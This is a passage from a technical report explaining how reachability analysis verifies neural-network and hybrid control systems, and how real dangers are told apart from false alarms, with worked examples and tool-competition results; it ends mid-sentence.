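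A *star set* has a centre and generators like a zonotope, but it can also carry linear inequalities that restrict the error terms. This helps when a system crosses a guard, because cutting a zonotope along a flat boundary usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope, such as the triangle of states in the unit square with x + y ≥ 1.5. A star set represents this triangle exactly by adding that inequality. It can also follow a ReLU neuron exactly if the verifier cuts the set where the neuron switches on and continues with both parts. But each undecided neuron can double the number of sets, and finding a variable's range requires solving an optimisation problem instead of adding up numbers.

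*Hybrid zonotopes* hold all the parts in one description by including error terms that can only be −1 or 1. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses them to represent exact reachable sets for networks that carry an internal memory from step to step. Each undecided neuron adds one two-valued term, four ordinary error terms and three equations. N two-valued terms have up to 2ᴺ combinations, so the user can cap their number. The method then uses a simple score to estimate which neurons would add the most error if approximated, represents those exactly, and approximates the rest. Raising the cap never makes the set larger, and a high enough cap makes it exact.

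### Linear bounds for neural networks

Most verifiers for large networks approximate undecided neurons with straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, Li and colleagues use the bounds

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's graph. A neuron whose input never changes sign needs no approximation, because it is already linear over that range.

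These lines remove the false alarm in the network that computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For x in [−1, 1], the upper bounds of the two neurons are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. Their sum is

(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1,

which is the exact maximum, so the network provably stays below the limit of 1.5. Unlike the interval bounds, which added up to 2, these bounds still contain x when the verifier adds them, so the two x terms cancel. On any input interval [−a, b] around zero, the same method gives the exact maximum, whichever of a and b is larger. It remains loose in the middle, though. At x = 0 the linear bound still allows an output of 1, while the network outputs 0, and later layers of a deeper network could magnify that gap.

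CROWN, a 2018 method, computes such bounds for whole networks by working backwards from the output. To find an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that raises the output with its upper line and each neuron that lowers the output with its lower line. It then substitutes the previous layer's weighted sums, which are exact, and repeats these steps until only the network's inputs remain. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the calculation used to train networks.

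The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs an input range for every neuron. The CROWN analysis in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) starts from plain intervals and then tightens them, which leaves fewer neurons undecided. Running the backward procedure separately for each neuron gives tighter ranges but takes many passes instead of one.

In a closed loop, linear bounds help most if they cover the controller and the machine together. The vehicle that steers towards the centre of its lane has the new position x + 0.1u, with u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). If x lies in [−w, w], replacing the neurons with lines gives the upper bound

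x + 0.1·((w − x)/2 − αx) = (0.95 − 0.1α)x + 0.05w.

The upper bound is largest at x = w, where it equals (1 − 0.1α)w, and the lower bound is symmetric. Whether the computed interval shrinks therefore depends on α.

| Analysis of the lane-keeping vehicle | Factor per step | Half-width after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals, network and vehicle in turn | 1.1 | 117 |
| Linear bounds, α = 0 | 1 | 1 |
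| Linear bounds, α = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Linear bounds, α = 1 | 0.9 | 0.005 |
| Exact | 0.9 | 0.005 |

The best α varies with the network and property, and Li and colleagues' program can search for it. Shen and Chou point out that earlier tools combining Taylor models with CROWN typically passed plain intervals between the two, which loses the relation between state and command. Their tool passes linear forms in both directions. In tests on a single simulated quadrotor, it took about as long as the interval tool immrax and gave much tighter sets. The bounds from immrax became infinite in up to 95 per cent of cases.

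### Branch and bound

Splitting the input set can make even plain interval arithmetic precise. If the verifier splits [−1, 1] at 0, the |x| network has one neuron switched off on each side. Interval arithmetic then gives [0, 1] for both halves, which removes the false alarm without linear bounds.

*Branch and bound* automates the cutting:

1. Put the whole input set on a list.
2. Take a piece from the list and compute bounds for it.
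3. If the bounds prove the property on that piece, discard it.
4. Otherwise, cut the piece in two and put both parts on the list.
5. Return to step 2 until the list is empty.

If the list is empty, the property holds on every piece and therefore on the whole set. A piece that contains a real violation cannot pass step 3, so tools also set a time limit and search for violations as they run.

Splitting the input range into smaller pieces gives tighter bounds because variables vary less within each piece. For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 1 with one piece, 0.5 with two, 0.3 with ten and 0.255 with a hundred. The true maximum is 0.25, so going from ten pieces to a hundred reduces the excess by a factor of ten. Splitting reduces the error more when the approximation is more accurate. Halving the range of θ makes the error interval for cos θ about 4 times narrower with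 a constant approximation and about 16 times narrower with 1 − θ²/2.

The difficulty is the number of pieces. If the verifier divides each of d uncertain variables into k intervals, every interval of one variable combines with every interval of the others, which makes

k × k × … × k = kᵈ

pieces. Ten intervals per variable mean 100 pieces for two variables, 10,000 for four and a trillion for twelve. What counts is the number of variables that actually vary in the set being split. The robot has four state variables, but it starts at rest with heading zero, so splitting its starting set involves only x and y.

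Branch and bound often needs far fewer than kᵈ pieces, because it cuts only where the proof fails. The choice of which side to cut also matters, and the simplest rule is to halve the longest. Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply each side's length by the size of that variable's coefficient in the linear bound, then halve the side with the largest product. If the bound is 10x + 0.1y and the piece is 1 wide in x and 2 wide in y, the simplest rule cuts y, although x changes the bound fifty times as much across the piece. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at once, so the extra work does not always mean a long wait.

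In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting into eight pieces cut the volume of the computed set from 92 to 28, while the runtime rose only from 2 to 5 milliseconds. Splitting helped less for a simulated arm with ten joints and uncertain joint velocities. Using 512 pieces reduced the computed horizontal range of the arm's tip from 0.84 to 0.74, while simulated runs covered a range of 0.48. Halving each of the ten velocity ranges once would have taken 1,024 pieces.

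### Bounding several time steps together

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes *concrete* analysis, which computes a box after every step, from *symbolic* analysis, which treats several steps as one problem. Symbolic analysis keeps the states in between as unknowns, linked by equations to the states before and after them, and a solver computes a box only for the last step.

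In the rotating square example, a full turn takes 1,000 steps. Boxing after every step makes the final set 515 times too wide. Boxing after every 125 steps, or 45 degrees, makes it 16 times too wide, and boxing only at the end gives the exact square.

For a neural controller, each additional step adds another copy of the network and the dynamics to the problem, and the solver may have to check many combinations of active and inactive neurons. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* therefore analyses the steps in blocks. For a car model with 50 steps, it divides the first 47 into four blocks of ten and one of seven, and covers the last three by working backwards from the goal or the unsafe region. With the medium-sized controller, this proved the car safe in 260 seconds, compared with 1,158 seconds for forward analysis alone. On an easier problem with a moving cart, the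 backward part made the proof slower.

The backward part also adds over-approximation error, because it must start from a wide guess about where the earlier states could lie. The method computes a box from that guess, then repeats the computation with the box as the new guess until the volume hardly changes. For a model of aircraft attitude with the smallest of three controllers, this repetition cut the volume about 200-fold but took 15 times as long.

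Stepwise analysis can still be the better choice when speed matters. Shen and Chou found that CROWN gave slightly tighter sets when it bounded ten steps jointly, but their own stepwise program ran about 100 times faster.

### Hamilton-Jacobi grids

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis avoids the wrapping effect because it stores a number at each point of a fixed grid over the states instead of moving a set through the state space. In a typical safety analysis, this number is the closest that a run from that state comes to the unsafe set U within the time horizon, counted as negative inside U. The program starts with a horizon of zero, where the number is the distance to U, and lengthens the horizon step by step, updating each point from its neighbours according to a differential equation. At the end, the states with negative values are those from which the system can enter U. They can form a region of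 any shape, and the program never has to enclose it in a box.

The grid takes the most computation. With 100 points along each axis, two variables need 10,000 points, the robot's four need 100 million and a quadrotor's twelve need 10²⁴. Unlike branch and bound, a uniform grid covers all the variables and requires as much computation for harmless regions as for dangerous ones.

Grids also have a discretisation error, because the program computes values only at the grid points and estimates them in between. Take a single variable with grid points at 0 and 1, and let the unsafe states be those from 0.4 to 0.6. Both grid points are 0.4 away from the unsafe states, so interpolation gives a distance of 0.4 everywhere between them and misses the unsafe region entirely. An over-approximation never misses unsafe states in this way. To make the result sound, the program can subtract a safety margin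 from every value. A margin of half the grid spacing is enough in this example, but it marks every state between 0 and 1 as possibly unsafe, which is over-approximation error again. A finer grid reduces the problem but needs more points.

### Training a controller for tight bounds

Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different bounds. Adding 10·ReLU(x) and subtracting it again through separate neurons doesn't change the output of the |x| network, but it widens the interval bound on [−1, 1] from [0, 2] to [−10, 12]. Training can discourage weights of this kind.

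In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) ran CROWN in every round of training and penalised controllers for large reachable sets, as well as for hitting obstacles and missing the goal. They trained two controllers for a simulated vehicle, one with a heavy penalty on set volume and one with a light penalty. The vehicles behaved almost identically in simulation, but the computed sets were much tighter for the controller trained with the heavy penalty.

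A similar vehicle with a linear controller passed the obstacles safely in every simulated run, yet its computed sets overlapped one of them. A neural controller trained in the same way reached the goal in 24 steps, and its computed sets avoided both obstacles. In another experiment, Chaudhury and colleagues added a penalty for sets that keep changing late in the run. The computed set at step 23 then lay inside the set at step 22, which proves that the modelled vehicle, once in the step-22 set, never leaves it, even after the time horizon ends.

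Training of this kind takes longer because each round includes a reachability analysis, and Shen and Chou report a slight loss of accuracy with their version. A penalty encourages tight bounds but doesn't guarantee them, so the finished controller still has to pass verification. Because training changes the system rather than the verifier, the resulting proof covers only the new controller and doesn't show whether an earlier alarm about the old one was false.

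## How can one tell a real danger from a false alarm?

For the |x| network with inputs from −1 to 1, the interval bound [0, 2] triggers an alarm whether the output limit is 1.5 or 0.9. The network exceeds only the 0.9 limit, for example at x = 1, so the alarm for 1.5 is false.

Tighter bounds, such as the linear ones, settle the question only for the limit of 1.5. Every sound bound must include the output 1, so it overlaps the outputs above 0.9. Unless the whole computed set lies inside the unsafe set U, proving danger requires either a witness (an input that leads to an unsafe output) or a proof that one exists.

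### Searching for a witness

The simplest search picks starting states and disturbances at random, simulates each run and checks whether it enters U. A tenth of the network's inputs break the limit of 0.9, so 44 random inputs have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If the limit were 0.9999, only one input in 10,000 would break it, and 44 random inputs would almost certainly include none. More variables can make violations even rarer. If a violation requires each of six starting values to lie in the top tenth of its range, only one random start in a million qualifies.

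Extreme starting values are often a better guess. One problem in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe uses a simple aircraft model with six uncertain starting values. The aircraft's sideways position must stay between −1 and 1. The developers of JuliaReach set all six starting values to their maximums, and the aircraft left the permitted range within seven rounds of commands.

*Falsification* tools automate the search by scoring each run, for example by its smallest distance from U, with a negative score if the run enters U. For the limit of 0.9, an input x scores 0.9 − |x|. A gradient-based search repeatedly computes which small change to the start would lower the score and makes that change. From x = 0.3, it moves right until it reaches x = 1, which is a witness.

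The same search can get stuck. Suppose the permitted inputs run from −0.5 to 1. From x = −0.3, moving left lowers the score, so the search ends at −0.5, where the output is only 0.5, and never reaches x = 1. A third of the possible first guesses end there, so a single search is not enough.

Systems that switch between modes are harder to search, because a small change at the start can send the run into a different mode and make the score jump. Bogomolov and colleagues use the verifier's inconclusive result as a guide. Their reachability analysis produces *abstract counterexamples*, each of which is a sequence of modes and computed sets that leads from the starting set to an overlap with U. An optimiser then looks for a run that follows the sequence:

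1. It places one piece of a run in each mode, with its own starting state and duration. Each piece obeys the equations of its mode, but the pieces need not join up.
2. It adds up the gaps between the pieces, any violations of the switching conditions and the distance from the last piece to U.
3. It adjusts the starting states and durations to reduce this total. If the total falls to zero, the pieces join into a single run that enters U.

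The computed sets limit where each piece can start and how long it can last. The search found a witness in all 19 test cases with these limits and in 7 without them. Over-approximation error still made some searches slow. In one case, an object moving through 25 regions, the program took about ten hours and tried 231 abstract counterexamples before it found a real run.

*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses computed sets to search for dangerous behaviour in control software. A program that chooses among three branches in each of 20 cycles has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences of choices. The tool groups these sequences and bounds the safety score of each group. If the bounds prove a group safe, the tool discards it and searches the others. In tests on models of a water tank and a car engine, this shortened the search for violations by up to 98 per cent.

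### Validated simulation

An ordinary simulation follows a run only approximately, so it can enter U when the exact run does not. Suppose the rotating system from the wrapping example starts at (1, 0), so the exact run stays at distance 1 from the origin. Euler's method, a basic way of simulating such equations, moves the state in a straight line during each time step. With steps of 0.1, each step takes the state slightly further out, and after one full turn the simulated x is 1.37. If U is the set of states with x ≥ 1.2, the simulation shows a false violation.

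Simulation errors can also hide a danger. The backward Euler method, which uses the direction of motion at the end of each step, pulls the simulated state inwards. With the same step length, the simulated x never falls below −0.86, so the simulation misses an unsafe region at x ≤ −0.95 that the exact run enters. More accurate methods make such errors much smaller, but an ordinary simulation gives no guaranteed bound on them.

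A *validated simulation* encloses the run in a narrow over-approximation, or tube, that covers all numerical error. The verifier runs its usual analysis, but from one starting state and with one fixed disturbance. Because the starting set has no width, dependency and wrapping cause much less error than with a large box. If the tube lies wholly inside U at some moment, the exact run is in U at that moment. If the tube only overlaps U, the result is inconclusive, and the user can try a more precise analysis or a run that goes deeper into U.

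The user can also let the disturbance vary within its permitted range. If the tube still ends up entirely inside U, this proves that this start leads to a violation under every permitted disturbance. However, the tube is wider, so it may extend outside U even if some disturbances cause a violation.

CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA repeats that run with reachability analysis to validate it because, as Sasaki and colleagues write, "simulations are not sound". Tools differ in the evidence they require before reporting a violation. For one double-pendulum controller, CROWN-Reach uses an ordinary simulation that starts with all four state variables equal to 1.3. JuliaReach encloses the run from the same start in a validated tube. The competition's results list both as "falsified", although JuliaReach's evidence is stronger.

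JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to produce this result. It took 14 minutes and used 72 starting boxes to prove that another double-pendulum controller met a different specification. One unsafe run is enough to prove a system unsafe, but a safety proof has to cover every run.

Ordinary simulation is more trustworthy when the model moves in discrete steps. In the competition's aircraft collision-avoidance problem, a formula gives each next state exactly, so a simulation differs from the model only by rounding error. CROWN-Reach found all its violations in that problem by random simulation.

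### Under-approximations

A verifier can also prove that a dangerous run exists without finding one. If every state in a computed set is reachable and the set overlaps U, some reachable state is unsafe.

*Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems* (Goubault and Putot, 2019) constructs such sets from bounds on slopes. One example is the function f(x) = x² − x for x between 2 and 3. Its slope, 2x − 1, lies between 3 and 5, and its value at the midpoint x = 2.5 is 3.75.

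Moving right by 0.5 raises f by at least 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, so f(3) is at least 5.25. Moving left by 0.5 lowers f by at least 1.5, so f(2) is at most 2.25. Because f is continuous, it takes every value in between, so [2.25, 5.25] is an under-approximation of its range. The largest slope gives the over-approximation 3.75 ± 5 × 0.5, or [1.25, 6.25]. The true range is [2, 6].

Together, the two sets can support either verdict:

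| Over-approximation | Under-approximation | Verdict | Example for x² − x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses U | Misses U | Safe | Outputs above 7 are unsafe |
| Overlaps U | Overlaps U | Unsafe | Outputs above 5 are unsafe |
| Overlaps U | Misses U | Undecided | Outputs above 5.5, or above 6.1, are unsafe |
| Misses U | Overlaps U | Impossible unless a set is wrong | None |

The undecided row contains both real dangers and false alarms. The function does exceed 5.5, since f(3) = 6, but it never exceeds 6.1.

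The method proves nothing useful if the slope can be zero or change sign, because then it can't guarantee that the output rises or falls. This happens with the |x| network on [−1, 1], whose slope is −1 on the left and 1 on the right. Splitting the interval at zero solves the problem. On [0, 1] the slope is always 1 and the under-approximation is [0, 1], so some outputs provably exceed the limit of 0.9.

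For a system that changes over time, f is the function that takes a starting state to the state at time t. It usually has no known formula, but the method needs only two over-approximations. The first is a tube around the run that starts in the middle of the starting set. The second bounds how strongly each variable at time t responds to each starting value, and the method uses these bounds as the slope.

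Goubault and Putot apply the method to a car whose controller steers it towards position 1, where the start and two controller settings are uncertain. Their over-approximation does not reach position 1 within five seconds, so the model is safe if U begins there. Their under-approximation goes beyond 0.95 within four seconds, so the model is unsafe if U begins at 0.95. They also prove that for every value of one setting, some start and some value of the other setting lead to this violation.

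This method computes a separate interval for each variable. For the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the interval [0, 1] is a valid under-approximation for x and for y, but the unit square the two intervals form is not. Treating the square as reachable would "prove" a nonexistent danger in the corner. The intervals can therefore prove danger directly if U depends on a single variable, such as speed, but not for the robot's obstacle, which is defined by both x and y.

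Under-approximations can also take much longer to compute. For a quadrotor model with 14 variables, Goubault and Putot took 6.3 seconds to compute the over-approximation alone and 996 seconds to compute both approximations.

Peter O'Hearn's *incorrectness logic* applies the same idea to computer programs. Traditional program logic describes a set that contains every possible result and perhaps some impossible ones, while incorrectness logic describes a set that contains only possible results. Suppose a program doubles a whole number between 0 and 10. "A whole number from 0 to 20" is a valid description in the traditional logic, even though the program never outputs 7. "2 or 4" is valid in incorrectness logic because the program can output both, so if 4 counts as an error, the program certainly has a bug.

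### Tightening both sets until one decides

Wetzlinger, Kochdumper and colleagues (2023), in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Reachability Analysis with Support Functions*, turn the decision table into an automatic procedure. If U lies beyond a flat boundary, such as x ≥ 1.4, the procedure only has to find out how far the reachable set extends in that direction. It computes a lower and an upper limit for this distance:

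- If the upper limit stays below the boundary throughout the time horizon, the model is safe.
- If the lower limit passes the boundary at any time, the model is unsafe.
- Otherwise, the program shortens the time step and computes both limits again.

The lower limit considers only the states at the ends of each time step and disturbances that stay constant within a step. The model permits all of these runs, so the reachable set must extend at least this far. The upper limit also covers disturbances that vary within a step, and it adds a margin for runs that reach further out between the ends of a step.

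The rotating square [−1, 1]² shows how the limits close in. During the first unit of time, its furthest extent in x is cos t + sin t, which peaks at about 1.414. Over a step of length Δt, no run's x-coordinate bulges more than √2·Δt²/8 beyond the straight line between its two end values. Adding this allowance to the lower limit gives an upper limit:

| Time step | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
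| 1 | 1.382 | 1.559 |
| 0.5 | 1.382 | 1.426 |
| 0.25 | 1.413 | 1.424 |
| 0.125 | 1.413 | 1.416 |

If U begins at x = 1.4, steps of 1 and 0.5 are inconclusive, but a step of 0.25 proves the model unsafe. The witness is the run from the corner (1, 1), which reaches x = 1.413 at time 0.75. If U begins at x = 1.42, the model is safe, and a step of 0.125 proves it.

Both limits approach the exact extent as the time step shrinks, so the procedure eventually decides every case in which the reachable set does not end exactly at the boundary. It can also handle any convex unsafe set. If the model is unsafe, the procedure returns a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that lead into U. Wetzlinger and colleagues leave rounding errors out of their analysis, so a user who needs a strict guarantee should check this witness with a validated simulation.

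An earlier paper by Wetzlinger and colleagues instead constructs the under-approximation by proving an upper limit on the over-approximation error and trimming the over-approximation by that amount. For example, if the computed interval for a variable is [0, 10] and extends at most 0.5 too far at either end, the variable can take every value from 0.5 to 9.5.

### Working backwards from the unsafe set

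A verifier can also work backward from U to compute which earlier states lead there. If there are disturbances, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* distinguishes two sets of such states. The *may set* contains the states from which at least one permitted disturbance leads into U, while the *must set* contains those from which every permitted disturbance does.

Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at position 10 and moves forward by 0.5 in each step, plus or minus a disturbance of up to 0.2. From position x, it ends the next step between x + 0.3 and x + 0.7. It may hit the wall in that step if x is at least 9.3, and it must hit it if x is at least 9.7. From 9.5, the outcome depends on the disturbance.

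A safe model has to avoid the unsafe region U under every permitted disturbance. The model is therefore unsafe if even one permitted starting state is in the may set, which contains the states from which some permitted disturbance leads to U. An under-approximation of the may set contains only such states, so it proves the model unsafe if it overlaps the starting set. An over-approximation can include other states, so it can prove only safety, which it does if it doesn't overlap the starting set. The must set contains the states from which every permitted disturbance leads to U. If an under-approximation of the must set overlaps the starting set, a violation is unavoidable from at least one starting state.

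The must set cannot prove safety, even if a verifier computes it exactly. A vehicle that starts at 9.5 is outside the must set but may still hit the wall.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* describes several ways to under-approximate the must set. One method starts with a box that over-approximates the may set and shrinks it until all its successors are in the target. If the vehicle's target is [10, 12], the may set is [9.3, 11.7], with midpoint 10.5 and half-width 1.2. Reducing the half-width to 0.8 gives [9.7, 11.3], from which every permitted step ends between 10 and 12.

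Other versions sample points, test whether all successors of each point land in the target, and fit a box to the results. Bad states may lie between the samples, so the program accepts the box only after an over-approximate forward analysis confirms it. FABRIC uses must sets to prove that a system reaches its goal. If the target is instead the unsafe region U, the same calculation finds states from which the system can't avoid a violation.

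### Counterexample-guided refinement

If a verifier can show that an alarm is false, it can use the alarm to decide where it needs more precision. Edmund Clarke and colleagues introduced this procedure in 2000 under the name *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. It works on an *abstraction*, a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the original and usually some others:

1. Check whether the abstraction has a path from the starting set to U. If it has none, the original model is safe.
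2. If there is a path, take it as an abstract counterexample.
3. Check whether the original model has a run that follows this path. If so, that run is a witness and the model is unsafe.
4. If no run follows the path, the counterexample is *spurious*. Find where the path breaks down, make the abstraction more precise there and return to step 1.

For example, a counter that holds a digit from 0 to 9 could start at 0 and increase by 2 at each step, going from 8 back to 0 and from 9 to 1. If the unsafe value is 7, the counter is safe because it only holds even digits.

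Suppose the abstraction has two groups, the digit 7 and all the other digits. Since 5 leads to 7, the abstraction contains a path from the starting group to the unsafe one. The original counter cannot follow this path, because its first step goes from 0 to 2. The path is spurious and arises because the abstraction puts 0 and 5 in the same group.

Moving 5 into its own group removes this path but leaves a longer one, because 3 leads to 5. The procedure then has to separate 3, 1 and 9 in turn. After these four refinements, the starting group contains only even digits and no path to 7 remains. Dividing the digits into even and odd would have achieved this in one refinement, so the choice of what to separate greatly affects the amount of work.

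In reachability analysis, the abstract counterexample is a sequence of computed sets that ends in an overlap with the unsafe region U. Refinement can mean splitting a set, describing it more precisely or using a more detailed model. Branch and bound also splits sets, but it does so wherever the bounds fail to prove safety, without needing to examine a particular path first.

The check in step 3 is harder for continuous systems because a program can follow every digit of the counter but can't try every starting state in a box, so a failed search for a matching run does not prove that the path is spurious. Proving that requires something more, such as a tighter over-approximation that follows the same path and misses U. The check can therefore end with neither a witness nor a proof that the alarm is false.

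Bogomolov and colleagues use a similar loop to improve the search for a witness instead of the abstraction. If a candidate run leaves the region that a mode permits, the program adds a penalty at that moment and searches again. The loop can find witnesses but cannot prove the model safe.

### When a search finds nothing

Wetzlinger (2024) points out in *Toward Automated Verification of Dynamical Systems Using Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis* that a successful falsification search proves the model unsafe, provided that the witness is valid, but an unsuccessful one is inconclusive. For example, in tests by Bogomolov and colleagues, the search that used the computed sets missed a real danger on the smallest navigation problem. It found a run for only one of two abstract counterexamples, while the search without those sets found runs for both.

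If n independent random simulations all turn out safe, one can be 95 per cent confident that the probability of a violation in such a run is below about 3/n, which is 0.06 per cent for 5,000 runs. This bound applies only to initial states and disturbances drawn in the same way as in the test, and it never reaches zero. A gradient-based search gives no such bound, because its runs are not independent random samples.

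Simulations can prove safety if a separate argument covers the cases between them. For example, 21 inputs to the |x| network, spaced 0.1 apart from −1 to 1, give a largest output of 1. Any input between these is within 0.05 of one of them, and the output never changes faster than the input, so no output can exceed 1.05. This proves that the network meets the limit of 1.5. Wetzlinger and colleagues describe methods that extend this reasoning to moving systems by enlarging each simulated run enough to cover its neighbours. The enlarged runs are again an over-approximation, so they can also cause false alarms.

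## How often do inconclusive overlaps turn out to be false alarms?

Nobody knows a general rate, and no single rate could hold for every system, because the rate depends on where the unsafe states lie. With the interval bound [0, 2] for the |x| network, output limits of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 all produce false alarms, but the alarms at limits of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 are real.

The evidence therefore consists of individual cases in which one analysis was inconclusive and another gave a definite result. Most come from the yearly tool competition and studies of aircraft collision avoidance.

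### Cases that another tool settled

The competition is useful here because it runs several tools on the same problems and hardware. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) on 12 problems. Some problems have several controllers or assumptions, making 23 variants in all. At least one tool proved safety or arrival at a goal for 14 variants, the tools found violations in seven, and two remained unresolved.

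For five of the variants, at least one tool tried and failed to solve the problem. The table lists these five and adds the airplane problem as an example of a real violation.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Inconclusive | Proved in 67 s, 225 pieces | Proved in 825 s, 72 pieces | Safe |
| Quadrotor | Proved in 33 s | Proved in 3,466 s, 1,024 pieces | Inconclusive | Reaches its goal |
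| Robot with obstacle, standard controller | Proved in 412 s | Proved in 135 s, 640 pieces | Inconclusive | Safe, and reaches its goal |
| Spacecraft docking | Inconclusive | No result | Inconclusive | Open |
| CartPole | Proved only for a smaller starting set | Inconclusive | No result | Open |
| Airplane | Violation in 7 s | Violation in 6 s | Violation in 2 s | Unsafe |

The table omits immrax, which reported on six other variants and assumed that controllers react continuously instead of at fixed intervals.

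The double pendulum consists of two rods joined end to end, which a controller is meant to hold upright. All four state variables start between 1 and 1.3 and must stay between −1.7 and 2 for one second. CORA stopped after 5.6 seconds without a verdict. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved the specification after splitting the starting set, so CORA's alarm was false. CORA's developers had tuned their settings to balance precision against computing time, so the tool might have reached a verdict with different settings.

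The results for CORA and JuliaReach were reversed on the quadrotor problem. The aircraft has to climb to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there, starting from uncertain positions and velocities. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, while JuliaReach was not precise enough to prove it. CORA and JuliaReach were each inconclusive on a problem that the other solved, so neither is more precise in general. An engineer with only one of them would have had a false alarm on one of the two problems.

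In the airplane problem, by contrast, all three tools that tried it found a real violation. A verifier that only checked for overlap would have been inconclusive here too.

The two cases are still open for different reasons. In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaching another must stay below a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Simulated runs look safe, but the set CORA computes grows very rapidly over the 40-second manoeuvre. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the speed limit, the only nonlinear specification in the competition.

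In CartPole, a moving cart has to balance a pole. The controller issues a new command every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 rounds of commands, compared with 20 for the double pendulum and 50 for the quadrotor. Each round can add error, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools fail.

Other tools settled three of the five variants that at least one tool left open, and all three alarms were false. The share of false alarms among the five is therefore between 60 per cent, if the other two variants are both unsafe, and 100 per cent, if both satisfy their specifications.

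Another year of work on the tools did not narrow this range. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous round, which used the same 12 problems and included a fifth tool, NNV. The four tools that returned in 2026 reached essentially the same verdicts as before. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting the time for its double pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but this did not settle either open problem.

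### Two safe controllers, one much harder to verify

The obstacle-avoiding robot comes with two controllers, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its designers trained the standard controller on individual states and the robust controller on sets of states. Both controllers are safe and reach the goal, so any difference between their results comes from the verification.

CORA took about 180 times as long for the standard controller (412 seconds) as for the robust one (2.3 seconds). CROWN-Reach used 640 pieces and took 135 seconds for the standard controller, compared with 25 pieces and 22 seconds for the robust one. JuliaReach verified the robust controller in 8 seconds but could not verify the standard one.

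With a one-minute time limit, CORA would therefore have proved the robust controller safe and raised a false alarm about the standard one, only because the two were trained differently.

### How much a partial proof covers

When a tool cannot verify the whole starting set, its developers sometimes report a proof for a smaller one. The share of the original volume that this proof covers is the product of the reductions in each uncertain variable:

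| Problem and tool | Reduction | Share of the original volume |
|---|---|---|
| Docking, JuliaReach | 2 of 4 widths cut to 50% | 0.5² = 25% |
| CartPole, CORA | 4 of 4 widths cut to 40% | 0.4⁴ ≈ 2.6% |
| Quadrotor, JuliaReach | 6 of 6 uncertain widths cut to 1% | 0.01⁶ = 10⁻¹² |

The CartPole result covers 40 per cent of each width, which leaves out more than 97 per cent of the permitted starting states. JuliaReach's quadrotor proof covers one trillionth of the permitted starting states, but CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the rest safe, so the tiny share reflects JuliaReach's limited precision rather than a danger in the quadrotor.

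The docking proof covers the largest share, but it leaves out the starts that matter most. If d is the distance between the two spacecraft, the speed limit is

0.2 + 0.002054·d.

At the nearest permitted start, both coordinates are 70, so d is about 99 and the limit is about 0.403. Each velocity component can be as large as 0.28, which gives a speed of 0.396. That speed is less than 2 per cent below the limit before the controller acts.

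JuliaReach's smaller set halves the velocity components to 0.14, so the highest initial speed is 0.198, less than half the limit. The proof therefore covers only slow starts. The fast starts are a natural place to look for a violation, so the proof gives little reason to think that the remaining 75 per cent is safe.

Measuring by volume also gives every start equal weight. A real quadrotor may begin most of its flights near the centre of the starting set, and a small proved region there would cover a larger share of the flights than of the volume. The competition results do not report how often each start occurs, so they cannot show how large this effect is.

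### What share of flagged states are safe?

Yes-or-no verdicts do not show how much a method over-approximates. A finer comparison is to compute the states from which a system might enter the unsafe set, then measure how many of them a second method can show to be safe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) makes this comparison between NNV and the researchers' own program, RoVer-CoRe, which uses a Hamilton-Jacobi grid.

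The test system is a simulated rover that drives at 1 m/s towards a goal, with a round obstacle of radius 1 m in its path. A neural network steers it using estimates of its position and heading. Each position coordinate can be wrong by up to 0.5 m and the heading by up to 0.1 radians. For a given time horizon, both programs compute the set of positions and headings from which some sequence of errors within these limits could make the rover hit the obstacle.

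NNV starts from the obstacle and works backwards in time. Lin and colleagues divided the obstacle set into 100 slices by heading and had NNV enclose the result in a box after every step. For RoVer-CoRe, a separate verifier first bounded the network's commands, and RoVer-CoRe then used a grid with 100 points along each of three axes.

| Time horizon | RoVer-CoRe volume | NNV volume | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
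| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

At 2.5 seconds, NNV flags a volume of 365.3 (in square metres times radians) as possibly dangerous, and RoVer-CoRe flags 115.3. At least 68 per cent of the volume NNV flags is therefore safe according to RoVer-CoRe.

Both volumes include states in which the rover has already hit the obstacle. These have a volume of π × 2π, or about 19.7, and nobody would call them false alarms. Without them, the surplus looks larger but steadier:

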